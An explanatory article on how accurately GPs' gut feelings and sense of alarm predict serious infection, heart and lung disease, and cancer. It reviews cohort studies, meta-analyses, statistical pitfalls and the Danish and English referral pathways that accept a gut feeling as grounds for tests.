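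Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them a gut feeling and 26% of the others, and the difference remained large after adjustment for symptoms and signs. An antibiotic is a treatment rather than a further examination, so many clinicians may have let the feeling help them decide how to treat the child, not only whether to investigate further. Turnbull and colleagues conclude that some clinicians may overvalue the feeling.

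### Chest pain and breathlessness

Adults with chest pain or breathlessness give GPs a similar problem, because the cause may be a strained muscle or a heart attack. In interviews for *I Can't Find Anything Wrong*, GPs said a sense of alarm was one of the main reasons they referred patients with a suspected clot in the lungs, and they did not use a decision rule.

Barais, Fossard and colleagues (2020) tested GPs' sense of alarm with the Gut Feelings Questionnaire in *Accuracy of the general practitioner’s sense of alarm when confronted with dyspnoea*. Twenty-five French GPs saw a total of 235 patients with chest pain or breathlessness and completed the questionnaire straight after each consultation. The researchers collected the final diagnoses four weeks later.

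| | Life-threatening disease | Other cause | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sense of alarm | 29 | 53 | 82 |
| Sense of reassurance | 19 | 134 | 153 |
| Total | 48 | 187 | 235 |

Alarm raised the probability of a life-threatening disease from 20% to 35%, and reassurance lowered it to 12%. The likelihood ratio for alarm was 2.12, which is modest. A GP who sent all the reassured patients home without further checks would have missed 19 of the 48 life-threatening cases.

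The patients were probably sicker than usual. Only 25 of the 64 GPs who volunteered recruited any patients, and Barais and colleagues acknowledge that these GPs may have picked the more striking cases. By comparison, *Frequency of chest pain in primary care* (2017) reports life-threatening causes in 8.4% of patients with chest pain. If the likelihood ratios stayed the same, a GP's alarm would raise the probability of a life-threatening cause from 8.4% to about 16%, and reassurance would lower it to about 5%. The French researchers also counted asthma as life-threatening, and 13 patients had it. A GP may well have known about a patient's asthma already, which would explain the alarm.

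In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Determinants of GPs' Gut Feelings*, Elbi, Yokus and colleagues describe a plan to repeat the study in several European countries. They write that it "will demonstrate the predictive value of gut feelings", which is a strange claim to make before collecting the data.

In *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, Harskamp, Kleton and colleagues used records of 664 patients with chest pain at a Dutch out-of-hours service to test two versions of the HEART score. Hospitals use this score to judge the risk of heart trouble, but it includes a blood test that GPs often cannot get quickly. One version left the test out, and the other replaced it with the doctor's sense of alarm. The second seemed to work somewhat better, but both were less efficient than the doctors' unaided judgement, so a formal score may not be the best way to use the feeling.

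The rest of the consultation usually improves on a doctor's first intuition. In *Predictive ability of an early diagnostic guess*, GPs' early guesses about the cause of chest pain were right for 51% of 626 patients. By the end of the first consultation, after the history and examination, accuracy had risen by about 31 percentage points.

### The same feeling in the emergency department

Dinant and colleagues describe an early Flemish study in which GPs' gut feelings predicted serious heart or lung disease in 82% of 320 patients with chest pain. The 82% could be the share of sick patients who caused alarm or the share of all judgements that were right. *Chest pain in general practice or in the hospital emergency department* (Buntinx, Knockaert and colleagues, 2001) examined the same question in a large university hospital, where gut feelings distinguished much less well between serious and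 harmless cases. Dinant and colleagues suggest this may be because hospital staff test everyone immediately in a place where serious disease is much more common, and because the doctors who first see the patients are often young and inexperienced.

Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, did a similar study of 162 feverish children at a hospital emergency department in Riga, Latvia. Forty-six (28%) had a serious bacterial infection, compared with about 0.5% in the Flemish study. Doctors had a gut feeling in 23 of these 46 cases and in 19 of the other 116. Because serious infection was so common, the PPV was 55%, five times the Flemish figure for all children, even though the likelihood ratio was 3.1, compared with 22.4 in the Flemish study.

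Urbane and colleagues call the gut feeling "not significantly predictive", which is odd because the interval for its likelihood ratio, 1.9 to 5.1, excludes 1. They may mean that the feeling was too weak a predictor to rely on alone. The ratio was higher for qualified paediatricians (4.9) than for trainees (2.4), which fits the suggestion about inexperience, but the two groups' intervals overlap.

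Reassurance did better. Of the 46 children about whom the doctor felt reassured, only two (4%) had a serious bacterial infection. This is the most encouraging result for reassurance in these studies, but the sample was small and missed many of the least ill children, who had gone home before their parents could complete the survey.

The doctors in Riga had mostly never met the children before, so they could not tell whether a child was behaving unusually. Of the 23 children for whom the alarm was correct, 21 had recognised warning signs, so most of these alarms could probably be explained. The doctors also found the difference between gut feeling and clinical impression confusing, and the researchers dropped the question about clinical impression. This confusion makes it harder to generalise from the Flemish study, whose most interesting result depends on doctors being able to tell the two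 apart.

### Whose worry counts

If parents' worry influences doctors' gut feelings, it matters which parents doctors believe. *Physicians’ appraisal of parental concerns* (Cuypers, Dessers and colleagues, 2025) reports group interviews with 15 GPs and 15 paediatricians in Belgium. The doctors gave more weight to parents who had several children, worked in health care or told a clear and structured story. Most said a parent's age, gender and education did not matter much, though some admitted they might overestimate the medical knowledge of highly educated parents. One GP said, "If parents are worried, be on your guard regardless of any other factor."

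Urbane and colleagues found no difference in how well parents predicted serious infection according to their number of children, age or education. This doesn't support the doctors' preference for experienced parents, though discounting the worries of first-time parents seems reasonable, since they have less experience of childhood illness. The sample was too small to settle the question, and parental concern was a weak signal in Riga, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4.

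Language is another source of unequal treatment. Some of the Belgian doctors said they order tests sooner when parents struggle to explain their concerns. This may protect the child, but it also means more unnecessary tests for families who speak another language. A doctor could also miss the parents' worry altogether. Cuypers and colleagues warn that relying on gut feelings can legitimise such biases. Doctors who must give reasons might at least notice how much their judgement depends on a fact like "the mother is a nurse", which they can overlook when they leave the feeling unexplained.

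None of the accuracy studies compared false alarms and missed cases across social groups. Gut feelings could therefore have a good likelihood ratio on average and still work badly for some groups, such as the children of recent immigrants.

### Tests that follow an alarm

Doctors investigate patients more when they feel alarmed, which can make the feeling look more accurate than it is. Suppose two children have the same mild pneumonia, and the doctor feels alarmed about only one of them. That child gets an X-ray and a night in hospital, and the researchers count the alarm as correct. The other recovers at home, so the researchers record that child as healthy and count the lack of alarm as correct too. The effect could be substantial. In the Spanish study by Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues, GPs sent 25% of patients to an emergency department in the six months after a sense of alarm, compared with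 10% after a sense of reassurance. Some of that gap is expected, because the patients who caused alarm were more often ill.

Van den Bruel and colleagues reply that gut feeling was just as informative among the children who did not seem seriously ill, whom doctors had therefore not referred at first. But by their own counts, doctors referred at least one of these children immediately. The table includes six seriously ill children who had not seemed so. Of the 21 seriously ill children, nine were not referred immediately, and four of those nine had seemed seriously ill, so at most five of the six could have gone without an immediate referral.

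Early treatment can bias the results in the other direction. If a doctor acts on an alarm and prevents a hospital stay, it looks like a false alarm. Turnbull and colleagues considered this possibility because so many of the children who had caused alarm received antibiotics, but they cite two studies in which antibiotics did not reduce admissions for respiratory infections.

The best remedy would be to examine patients equally thoroughly whether or not the doctor felt alarmed, but that would mean many unnecessary tests for healthy children. The Flemish protocol does this in part by randomly assigning children for whom all four answers are no to either the blood test or usual care, so at least some of the children who worried nobody also have the test.

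## Prospective studies of cancer and other serious disease in adults

A cancer can take months to become obvious after a GP first feels uneasy, whereas a child with a serious infection usually gets visibly worse within days, so researchers have to follow adults for longer to learn whether the GP was right. The five main adult cohorts report positive predictive values (PPVs) from about 3% to 35%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked the doctors.

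### Suspecting cancer

Studies in Denmark, Norway and a group of six countries asked GPs about suspicion, which is different from a sense of alarm. A GP who suspects cancer already has a disease in mind, and often a reason such as weight loss or a lump, but a GP may feel a sense of alarm without either.

Hjertholm and colleagues (2014) asked 404 Danish GPs whether they suspected cancer or another serious disease in 4,518 adults, and followed the patients for six months. The GPs suspected serious disease in 5.7% of consultations. These patients had about a 10% chance of a new serious diagnosis within two months, three times the risk of the others, according to Olesen's report for Aarhus University, *General practitioners often turn out to be correct* (2014).

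In the same report, Hjertholm says GPs' suspicion is at least as good as the alarm symptoms that give patients fast access to hospital tests, noting that only about 5% of people with rectal bleeding have colorectal cancer. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 10% covers many serious diseases rather than a single cancer. Friedemann Smith and colleagues report that 8 of the 256 suspected patients (3.1%) had cancer. The suspicion was still informative, since only 22 of the other 4,262 patients (0.5%) had cancer.

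In Norway, Scheel and colleagues (2013) studied 396 GPs and 51,073 patients. The review by Friedemann Smith and colleagues has usable counts for 5,369 of these patients. Cancer was found in 58 of the 1,515 patients whose GP had suspected it (3.8%) and in 24 of the other 3,854 (0.6%). The review also states that, among patients with cancer, GPs were six times more likely to have suspected it than not. The counts give a ratio of about 2.4 (58 to 24), so the six is probably the study's odds ratio instead.

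Holtedahl, Vedsted and colleagues (2017), in *Abdominal symptoms in general practice*, did more to separate intuition from other grounds for suspicion. For ten working days, 493 GPs in Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands and Scotland recorded all 61,802 patients they saw aged 16 or over. If a patient had an abdominal symptom, the GP also noted how far symptoms, clinical findings and intuition each led them to suspect cancer. Intuition led GPs to suspect cancer at least slightly in 1,097 of the 6,264 patients with abdominal symptoms. Of those 1,097 patients, 64 (5.8%) had cancer, compared with 65 (1.3%) of the other 5,167.

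### Feeling that something is wrong

Donker, Wiersma and colleagues (2016), in *Determinants of general practitioner’s cancer-related gut feelings*, asked about gut feelings by name, but only about cancer. The researchers told 59 Dutch GPs to fill in a form whenever they noticed a gut feeling about cancer, whether or not the patient had symptoms that could explain it. The GPs sent in 366 forms over four years. Three months after each form, the researchers asked the GP for the diagnosis. Of the 336 patients with a known outcome, 118 (35%) had cancer, which is the top of the range.

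Weight loss was the most common trigger, followed by a visit from a patient who rarely came. Some GPs also reported gut feelings about abnormal test results or a lump they could feel, although a sense of alarm is supposed to arise without such specific indications. Lumps don't explain the high PPV, which would still be 33% without the 52 patients who had one.

Of the five cohorts, only the Spanish one asked the more general question. Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues invited 272 GPs in four provinces, and 155 took part. For at least one working day, each GP included consecutive adults with a new problem and completed the Gut Feelings Questionnaire after every consultation. The GPs had a sense of alarm in 22% of the 1,487 consultations and a sense of reassurance in 75%. The researchers then searched medical records for new diagnoses of cancer or other serious disease, and could assess 1,385 patients.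 The published percentages correspond to these counts at two months:

| | Serious disease | No serious disease | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sense of alarm | 38 | 272 | 310 |
| Sense of reassurance | 26 | 1,049 | 1,075 |
| Total | 64 | 1,321 | 1,385 |

Sensitivity was 59%, specificity 79% and the PPV 12%. The *negative predictive value*, the share of patients without the signal who do not have the disease, was 98%, but 95% of all these patients had no serious disease at two months, so a GP who felt reassured about everybody would have been right almost as often.

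The study also provides only weak evidence about cancer in particular. By six months 116 patients had a serious diagnosis, and only nine of them had cancer. Because so many GPs declined, the researchers missed their planned sample size, and they draw no conclusion about cancer alone.

### Why the predictive values differ so much

| Study | What the GP reported | How often | Outcome | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
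| Hjertholm, Denmark | Suspicion of serious disease | 5.7% of consultations | Cancer | 3.1% |
| | | | Any serious disease, 2 months | 9.8% |
| | | | Any serious disease, 6 months | 16.4% |
| Scheel, Norway | Suspicion of cancer | 28% of patients counted | Cancer | 3.8% |
| Holtedahl, six countries | Intuitive suspicion of cancer | 17.5% of patients with abdominal symptoms | Cancer | 5.8% |
| Oliva-Fanlo, Spain | Sense of alarm | 22% of consultations | Any serious disease, 2 months | 12.2% |
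| | | | Any serious disease, 6 months | 18.3% |
| Donker, Netherlands | Gut feeling about cancer | 366 reports in four years | Cancer, 3 months | 35% |

The three Danish rows cover the same doctors, patients and suspicions, but the PPV rises fivefold as the researchers count more diseases and wait longer. Donker and colleagues compare their 35% with the Danish 16.4%, which they describe as the predictive value of a suspicion of cancer. But the 16.4% covers all serious disease. The comparable Danish figure for cancer is about 3%, so the gap they had to explain was much larger than they thought.

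Most of that gap probably comes from how selectively the Dutch GPs reported, because a doctor who reports a gut feeling only when nearly certain will have a high PPV but miss almost all cases. On average, each GP sent in about three forms every two years, and about one of those concerned a patient who turned out to have cancer. A full-time GP in England sees around eight new cancers a year. If the Dutch number is anywhere near that, the GPs reported a gut feeling about only a small fraction of their cancer patients.

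A palpable lump or tumour had a PPV for cancer of 2.5% in *Diagnosing cancer in general practice* (Nylenna, 1986) and 48% in the Dutch study. This difference is probably because the Dutch GPs reported only the lumps that already worried them.

The PPV also depends on the mix of patients. Holtedahl and colleagues recorded whether GPs suspected cancer only in patients with abdominal symptoms, and 2.1% of these patients had cancer, about three times the share in the Danish study. The six-country PPV is therefore higher than the Danish one, although the Danish GPs' suspicion was more informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 4.8 against 2.9.

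### Two attempts to pool the results

In 2020, Friedemann Smith and colleagues combined four studies of cancer and found that the odds of cancer were 4.24 times as high when the GP had a gut feeling, with a 95% interval from 2.26 to 7.94. They compared this with the odds ratios for single symptoms, such as 4.3 for weight loss in lung cancer and 4.5 for nausea and vomiting in pancreatic cancer. On that comparison, a GP's gut feeling is about as informative as one fairly predictive symptom.

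The results of the four studies varied widely. I² in the review was 87%, meaning that about 87% of the variation was beyond what chance would produce. Nearly all of this excess variation came from one Danish study of patients whom GPs had already referred to a cancer pathway. When the reviewers left it out, the odds ratio rose to 5.43 (4.15 to 7.09) and I² fell to zero.

There is good reason to leave that study out, because a GP had worried about every patient in it, including those in the comparison group. But it was also the only one of the four to use the term "gut feeling". The Danish, Norwegian and six-country cohorts measured suspicion or intuition about cancer, so the result without it is more consistent but further from the sense of alarm that the consensus panels defined. An I² of zero from three studies is also weak evidence that they measured the same thing, and their GPs raised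 false alarms about 6%, 17% and 28% of the patients without cancer.

In 2023, Yao, Kaneko and colleagues pooled sensitivity and specificity instead, in *Gut feeling for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice*. Six studies met their criteria, and they could extract data from four. The pooled sensitivity was 0.40 (0.28 to 0.53) and the specificity 0.85 (0.75 to 0.92). None of the studies met every criterion of QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for the quality of accuracy studies.

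The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of studies and data. In a conference version of the review, *Gut instinct for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice*, Yao, Kaneko and Irving also pooled four studies but reported a sensitivity of 0.11 and a specificity of 0.99. By those figures, doctors rarely feel alarm but their alarm is fairly informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 11, whereas by the published figures they feel it often and the ratio is 2.7.

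### How a risk of 1.15% becomes 3%

Yao and colleagues calculate that a gut feeling reaches the 3% threshold that NICE uses for urgent investigation once more than 1.15% of the symptomatic patients have cancer. The calculation takes four steps:

1. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.85) = 0.40 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.67.
2. A PPV of 3% corresponds to odds of 3 to 97, or 0.0309.
3. The alarm multiplies the earlier odds by 2.67, so those must have been 0.0309 ÷ 2.67 = 0.0116.
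4. Odds of 0.0116 correspond to a probability of 0.0116 ÷ 1.0116, or 1.15%.

In a group of 10,000 patients with that risk, 115 have cancer. GPs feel alarm about 46 of them (40%) and 1,483 of the 9,885 patients without cancer (15%). Of the 1,529 alarms, 46 (3%) are correct.

The 1.15% threshold is only approximate. At the least favourable ends of both intervals (a sensitivity of 0.28 and a specificity of 0.75), the risk before the alarm would have to be about 2.7%. At the most favourable ends, it would have to be about 0.5%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the true threshold could easily be half or double 1.15%.

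Whether ordinary patients' risk of cancer reaches 1.15% depends on why they came. In the Danish cohort, which was not restricted to particular symptoms, only 0.7% had cancer. In the six-country study, the risk for patients with abdominal symptoms was well above that level, at 2.1%. Patients with fatigue, which on its own usually carries too low a risk for referral, were also above it, at 2.6% for men and 1.4% for women. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 2.67 would raise those two risks to about 6.6% and 3.6%. This assumes that the alarm is as informative in patients with fatigue as in others. It will be less informative if the GP was worried because of the fatigue itself or the patient's age.

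### Cancers that cause no alarm

A sensitivity of 0.40 means that GPs feel no alarm about 60% of the patients who have cancer. Among the 10,000 patients above, 8,471 caused no alarm, and this group includes 69 of the 115 cancers. The absence of alarm therefore lowers a patient's risk only from 1.15% to 0.8%. A GP who has another reason to investigate such a patient should give the absence of alarm little weight.

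Individual studies had similar results. GPs in the Danish cohort had not suspected any serious disease in 22 of the 30 patients with cancer. In the six-country study, they noted no suspicion on any grounds for a quarter of the cancer patients with abdominal symptoms. *Diagnosing pancreatic cancer in general practice* reports on 259 Danish patients who had seen their GP with symptoms of this cancer. At the first visit, the GP suspected cancer in 33%, another serious illness in 35%, and neither in the rest.

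Nylenna's older study gives the least support for being reassured when a GP doesn't suspect cancer. For up to two years, it followed 382 patients whose GPs suspected cancer, with 7,014 patients who weren't under suspicion as a control group. Fewer than one in ten suspicions were correct, and cancer was as common in the control group as in the area's population. People who go to a doctor may be sicker than average, so the lack of suspicion may still have indicated a lower risk than other patients had.

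Some missed cases in these studies don't reflect a failure of intuition. A patient may see a GP about a sore knee and have a heart attack six weeks later. In a study of all serious disease, this counts against the GP if they felt reassured about the knee. The problem is smaller for cancer, which has often been growing for some time, but an early tumour may cause no signs that a doctor could notice.

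### Experience and knowing the patient

GPs often say that their gut feelings have improved with practice, and the Dutch results seem to support this. Donker and colleagues found that 43% of the gut feelings of GPs over 50 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 27% for younger GPs. The proportion was 41% when the GP had known the patient for more than ten years and 28% otherwise.

These influences are hard to separate because older GPs have usually known their patients longer. Donker and colleagues therefore left length of acquaintance and years of experience out of their main model. Years of experience were also missing for 34 of the 59 GPs. In that model, the odds of a correct feeling rose by 3% with each year of the GP's age. When they accounted for many forms coming from the same doctors, the estimate stayed the same but was no longer statistically significant.

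Older doctors could have a higher PPV without judging better, because they may wait until they are surer before calling something a gut feeling. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to know how many cancers each group missed, but they collected no data on patients who caused no gut feeling. The Flemish study of children had such data, and its senior doctors were no more accurate than its junior ones.

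Results are also mixed on whether knowing the patient matters. In Spain, GPs felt alarm in 22% of consultations whether or not they already knew the patient, but this figure doesn't measure how often they were right. In the Netherlands, accuracy showed no clear pattern by how well the GP knew the patient. The feeling was correct for 40% of patients the GP knew very well, 30% of those they knew quite well and 47% of those they knew a little, though the last group had only 32 people.

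How often a patient usually consults also affects the doctor's worry. Jensen, Merrild and colleagues (2019), in *Association between GPs’ suspicion of cancer and patients’ usual consultation pattern*, found that Danish GPs suspected cancer less often in people who consulted frequently. This fits the Dutch GPs' alarm at seeing someone who rarely came. However, only 26% of the gut feelings triggered by such visits were correct, compared with an average of 35%, so the surprise of seeing these patients may worry doctors more than it should.

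Spanish GPs also felt alarm more often when the consultation was not in their native language, in 30% of cases compared with 20%. Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues did not test whether these extra alarms were correct. The patients might have been sicker, or the GPs might only have found them harder to judge through a language barrier.

### More tests, volunteer doctors and missing outcomes

Alarmed doctors order more tests, which can make their alarm look more accurate, as in the studies of children. In Norway, GPs investigated 89.5% of the patients they suspected of having cancer and 30.6% of the others. Over six months, Spanish GPs made referrals to outpatient specialists for 52% of the patients who had alarmed them and 32% of those who had reassured them.

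For cancer, longer follow-up partly solves this problem, because most cancers eventually cause symptoms that lead to a diagnosis whether or not the first doctor was worried. The Spanish results allow a rough check. In the first two months, patients in the alarm group were five times as likely to receive a serious diagnosis as those in the reassurance group (12.3% against 2.4%). If the alarm had only sped up the tests, the reassurance group should have had a higher rate of later diagnoses. But between two and six months, 19 of the remaining 272 patients in the alarm group (7.0%) and 33 of the remaining 1,049 in the reassurance group (3.1%) received a serious diagnosis.

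The alarm group's risk was still higher, but only about double. Faster testing therefore probably explains some but not all of the early difference. This check is imperfect because doctors kept seeing and testing the alarm group more often throughout the six months. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted follow-up for a third of the patients and probably delayed some diagnoses.

Another weakness is that the doctors may not have been typical. The 43% of Spanish GPs who declined may have had less interest or faith in gut feelings. Those who took part knew they were being studied, and Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues think this may have made them more suspicious than usual. The questionnaire's generous scoring may also have contributed to the 22% alarm rate, which was about four times the rate of suspicion in Denmark. In the Netherlands, some GPs sent in a single form and one sent in 60,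 so a few enthusiasts may have heavily influenced the result.

Volunteer bias was less of a problem for Holtedahl and colleagues, because 84% of the GPs they invited agreed to take part. They paid each GP €100, and another €50 for the follow-up. But they relied on the GPs to report later cancers, and only 315 of the 493 sent in forms about cancer patients, though some of the others may have had none to report. If a GP failed to report a cancer, the study would count the patient as healthy, and GPs may be more likely to remember cancers they had suspected.

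### What the feeling adds to the symptoms

GPs feel alarm more often about patients with symptoms that suggest cancer. In Spain, they felt it for 27% of patients with at least one such symptom and 16% of those with none. If the alarm is only a response to the symptom, it adds nothing to a referral rule that already lists that symptom.

Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues tried to separate the GP's sense of alarm from the patient's symptoms. Alarm was associated with 5.6 times the odds of a serious diagnosis at two months, and 5.3 times after adjustment for age, sex, the type and length of the visit and the presence of a cancer-related symptom. But the adjustment was too crude to show how much of the association symptoms explain. It only recorded whether a patient had any symptom from a long list, which included cough, constipation and unusual pain as well as coughing up blood, and 60% of the patients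 had at least one. It would treat a man with an ordinary cough the same as a man coughing up blood, so a GP's ability to tell them apart would be counted as gut feeling.

The six-country study suggests a larger role for symptoms. The raw odds ratio for intuitive suspicion was 4.9, and the adjusted one was 2.1, with an interval from 1.15 to 3.89. The two are not strictly comparable, because the adjusted ratio excludes recurrences. Still, roughly half or more of the apparent effect seems to have come from things the GPs had also recorded in other ways.

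GPs in the same study seldom suspected cancer on intuition alone. They suspected it in 85 of the 129 cancer patients with abdominal symptoms, and the symptoms were at least part of the reason in 76 of those. Intuition alone could therefore explain the suspicion in at most nine patients, and in some of them the GP may have felt a lump. GPs suspected cancer without citing symptoms in only about 160 patients altogether, and about 5.6% of these patients had cancer, compared with about 1% of patients with no recorded suspicion.

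Unlike the Flemish study of children, none of the five cohorts tested unexplained feelings separately from explainable judgements. Recent research has done little to fill this gap. Langue and colleagues searched 24,397 references for work on how GPs come to attribute non-specific symptoms to cancer. Eight papers met their criteria, and only two of those were purely quantitative.

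## Referral pathways that accept a gut feeling as a reason for tests

A GP who suspects cancer but can't tell which organ it is in may have nowhere obvious to send the patient, because hospitals organise most urgent cancer referrals by organ. Denmark and England have both created fast routes for such patients, and GPs in both countries cite gut feelings among their reasons for using them.

### Denmark's two decisions

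Denmark introduced urgent cancer referral in 2008 for patients with alarm symptoms. Vedsted and Olesen (2015) explain in *A differentiated approach to referrals from general practice* that this was not enough, because many cancer patients have no alarm symptoms and fewer than half started on one of the organ-specific pathways.

In 2012 Denmark therefore added a national pathway for serious non-specific symptoms, which has four steps:

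1. The GP orders a standard set of blood tests, urine tests and scans, known as the filter function.
2. The hospital sends the results to the GP within four working days.
3. The GP decides what to do next within eight working days. The GP can wait, refer the patient to an organ-specific pathway if the tests point to one, or refer to a diagnostic centre if nothing explains the symptoms.
4. The diagnostic centre takes over responsibility for finding the cause, with specialists from many fields available.

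A gut feeling can contribute to the first decision, but the GP makes the second after seeing the test results. Normal results don't end the investigation, because the diagnostic centres are for patients whose symptoms remain unexplained.

The pathway's first tests probably spared many patients a visit to a diagnostic centre. *The Danish cancer pathway for patients with serious non-specific symptoms and signs* (Ingeman, Christensen and colleagues, 2015) covers patients who entered the pathway at two hospitals in its first year. In Silkeborg, where the first scans were a chest X-ray and an abdominal ultrasound, GPs sent 59% of patients on to the diagnostic centre. In Aarhus, where patients had a CT scan instead, GPs sent on only 19%. Among the patients with cancer whose route was known, about two-thirds never went to a diagnostic centre, probably because the first tests had already pointed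 to an organ. Some of their GPs may instead have decided to wait, but the study could not determine how often that happened.

### Different conditions in different parts of England

England tried the idea in five pilot projects, the first of which opened in December 2016. Chapman, Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *First results from five multidisciplinary diagnostic centre (MDC) projects*, list the referral criteria. All five projects accepted "GP clinical suspicion", and Oxford's added "gut feeling" in brackets. Later services often use the second phrase on its own, but they attach different conditions to it:

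| Service | What the feeling is about | What the GP has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Greater Manchester | A cancer diagnosis | Describe the reasons clearly in the referral |
| Birmingham | A serious underlying condition | Refer the patient or speak to one of the team's clinicians |
| London | A possible serious cause | Arrange the first tests and use the local form |
| The centre that White and colleagues studied | Potential cancer | Send recent test results and a written account of the concern |

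The Greater Manchester wording comes from GM Cancer's *Referral criteria for non-site-specific pathways*, the Birmingham wording from University Hospitals Birmingham's *Non-specific symptoms pathway (VAGUE) for referring cancer patients*, and the London wording from NHS England's *Rapid Diagnostic Centres*.

Birmingham's version is closest to the sense of alarm that the consensus panels defined, a worry about a bad outcome from any cause. A GP in Greater Manchester has to be worried about cancer in particular, and GM Cancer excludes patients who are more likely to have another disease that a different specialist pathway covers.

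Some of the other criteria in Greater Manchester also depend on how worried the GP is. Fatigue or loss of appetite must normally have lasted four weeks, but a shorter time is enough if the GP is very concerned. Weight loss normally has to be documented, but a strong clinical suspicion of it is also enough. A GP's unease can therefore affect a referral even when the GP doesn't tick the box for gut feeling.

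As in Denmark, English GPs usually have to arrange some tests before referring a patient. In Birmingham, these are a chest X-ray, blood tests and a FIT, which looks for hidden blood in the stool. The results can change where the patient is referred, since a raised FIT result points to the bowel pathway and a raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate disease, points to urology.

### Reasons for a feeling that lacks indications

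Greater Manchester requires GPs to clearly describe the reasons for their gut feeling. This seems contradictory at first, because a sense of alarm is by definition a feeling without specific indications.

The condition makes sense if "reasons" means whatever made the GP worry, rather than evidence for a particular disease. Suppose a GP writes that a man who hadn't come in for ten years has now come twice in a month, looks grey and has given up his allotment. None of this suggests which organ is affected or would qualify him for an urgent referral by itself. But the hospital doctor learns more from it than from "gut feeling" alone, and can use it to decide what to ask and how much weight to give the worry. The Dutch and Belgian panel refused to define a gut feeling as one the GP can't explain, so many GPs should be able to write a note like this.

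Taken literally, Greater Manchester's wording would exclude the patient of a GP who can't say what is wrong, although that is when a separate criterion for gut feeling is most needed. Birmingham's offer of a conversation works better here, because a colleague's questions can help the GP work out what caused the worry, and the GP can also simply refer. A strict demand for reasons might also lead GPs to write down whatever sounds most respectable instead of what worried them.

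The older phrase, "clinical suspicion", has a different problem, which is that Oxford's referrals for it mix worry that GPs can explain with worry they can't, much as the Gut Feelings Questionnaire does. *NMR metabolomics and glycomics for cancer detection in patients with non-specific symptoms*, a study of patients on Oxford's pathway, describes the criterion as covering patients whose symptoms, taken together, seemed worrying enough to need urgent investigation. A GP can usually explain such a judgement, so it is closer to a clinical impression than to a sense of alarm, but Oxford's criterion covers both.

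### What GPs do before they refer

GPs who act on a gut feeling rarely present it on its own. For *GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk* (2021), Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues interviewed 19 GPs in Oxfordshire who had used the local pathway, SCAN (Suspected CANcer). The GPs described asking more questions, ordering more tests and reading the referral guidelines to see how they could make the patient fit. One said they tried to put the feeling into a form that a specialist nurse or junior doctor would recognise, because "we don't want the referral to be dismissed".

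Many GPs also discussed the case with colleagues. One GP, qualified for a year, said that describing a patient at the practice's referral meeting forced her to pick out the features that bothered her. Her colleagues might then say that their own gut feeling was that it was nothing, or that the features added up to alarm symptoms. This gives the GP a second opinion in a few minutes, although colleagues who hear only the worrying features could easily come to share a mistaken worry.

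How well hospital doctors receive a referral based only on a gut feeling seems to depend on who sends it. A GP with 26 years' experience said of senior hospital doctors that "if I'm not happy then they're not happy either", and that they would take the patient. A GP two years after qualifying, whose gut-feeling referrals had been poorly received, said, "I would never write, 'I've got a gut feeling' on a referral letter." Hospital doctors may be right to trust experienced GPs more, but the accuracy studies give only mixed support for doing so.

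White and colleagues interviewed 13 GPs in another part of England in 2023 and 2024. One GP recalled a patient who needed an urgent referral but met none of the criteria, and said, "I really fudged the numbers to get them into that". GPs have much less reason to do this when gut feeling is listed as a criterion. The records also become more useful, because researchers can't find out how often gut feelings are right if GPs record them as something else.

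Unlike the organ-specific forms, this centre's referral form had a box where GPs had to describe their concerns in their own words. Some GPs liked having their judgement taken seriously. One found the description a burden to write, particularly when the patient had seen several GPs and someone had to piece the story together.

The tests caused a more practical problem, because blood results had to be less than four weeks old and FIT results less than eight. GPs who diagnose partly by waiting to see whether symptoms pass might have to repeat the tests, which gave them a reason to refer sooner than they otherwise would.

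Several GPs worried about making referral too easy. One called the pathway an easy way to hand responsibility to somebody else, another called using it "lazy", and there was concern that too many referrals would make the patients who caused most worry wait longer. But GPs didn't refer everyone they tested. When the results were normal, they often watched and waited if the original worry was slight, and referred if they were still worried.

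The Oxfordshire GPs also described using their judgement to decide against referral. Guidelines call for urgent referral of people who cough up blood, but one GP pointed out that this might be normal for a patient who had done it for years. A GP who doesn't refer such a patient is treating a feeling of reassurance as final. Several GPs seemed to recognise this danger and said they might order tests even when they felt reassured, partly because they feared complaints.

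None of the 19 GPs could recall a mistaken gut feeling about cancer that had done harm. This is weak evidence, since all 19 had referred someone at least partly on a gut feeling and nobody checked their recollections against the records. The researchers had also invited GPs who had never cited gut feeling in a referral, but none replied.

### What patients think of it

In a companion study, *Building the case for the use of gut feelings in cancer referrals* (2021), the same research group interviewed 21 patients whose GPs had referred them to SCAN based on a gut feeling and at least one other criterion. Most supported doctors using gut feelings to get tests, but they were much warier of doctors using them to delay or refuse tests. One woman said she was relieved when her GP admitted to a gut feeling, because "I just felt I was being taken seriously".

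These patients had reason to view gut feelings favourably, since their GP's had got them seen quickly. People whose GP had felt reassured and sent them home might have answered quite differently. The participants were all white British, and only about 5% of the people the researchers wrote to responded.

One patient suggested that GPs should check how often their gut feelings are right, and said that if they were "one in ten right, then they've got a problem". One in ten is good by the standards of cancer referral. It is more than three times the 3% risk at which NICE advises urgent investigation, and slightly higher than the rate for all patients on the English pathways. Most people would probably agree with the patient, so GPs who tell patients they are acting on a gut feeling should probably also tell them that the tests will most likely find no cancer.

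### Cancer in patients with and without the feeling

Two of the studies compare referred patients whose GP recorded a gut feeling or suspicion with referred patients whose GP did not:

| Study | What the GP recorded | Cancer when recorded | Cancer when not recorded |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ingeman, Denmark | Gut feeling | 69 of 287 (24.0%) | 138 of 982 (14.1%) |
| Chapman, England | Clinical suspicion | 115 of 1,028 (11.2%) | 113 of 1,823 (6.2%) |

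In both countries, cancer was nearly twice as common when the GP had recorded the worry, but the likelihood ratios were small, at about 1.6 in Denmark and 1.4 in England. GPs had recorded no gut feeling for two-thirds of the Danish patients with cancer, so a referral pathway that required one would have excluded them.

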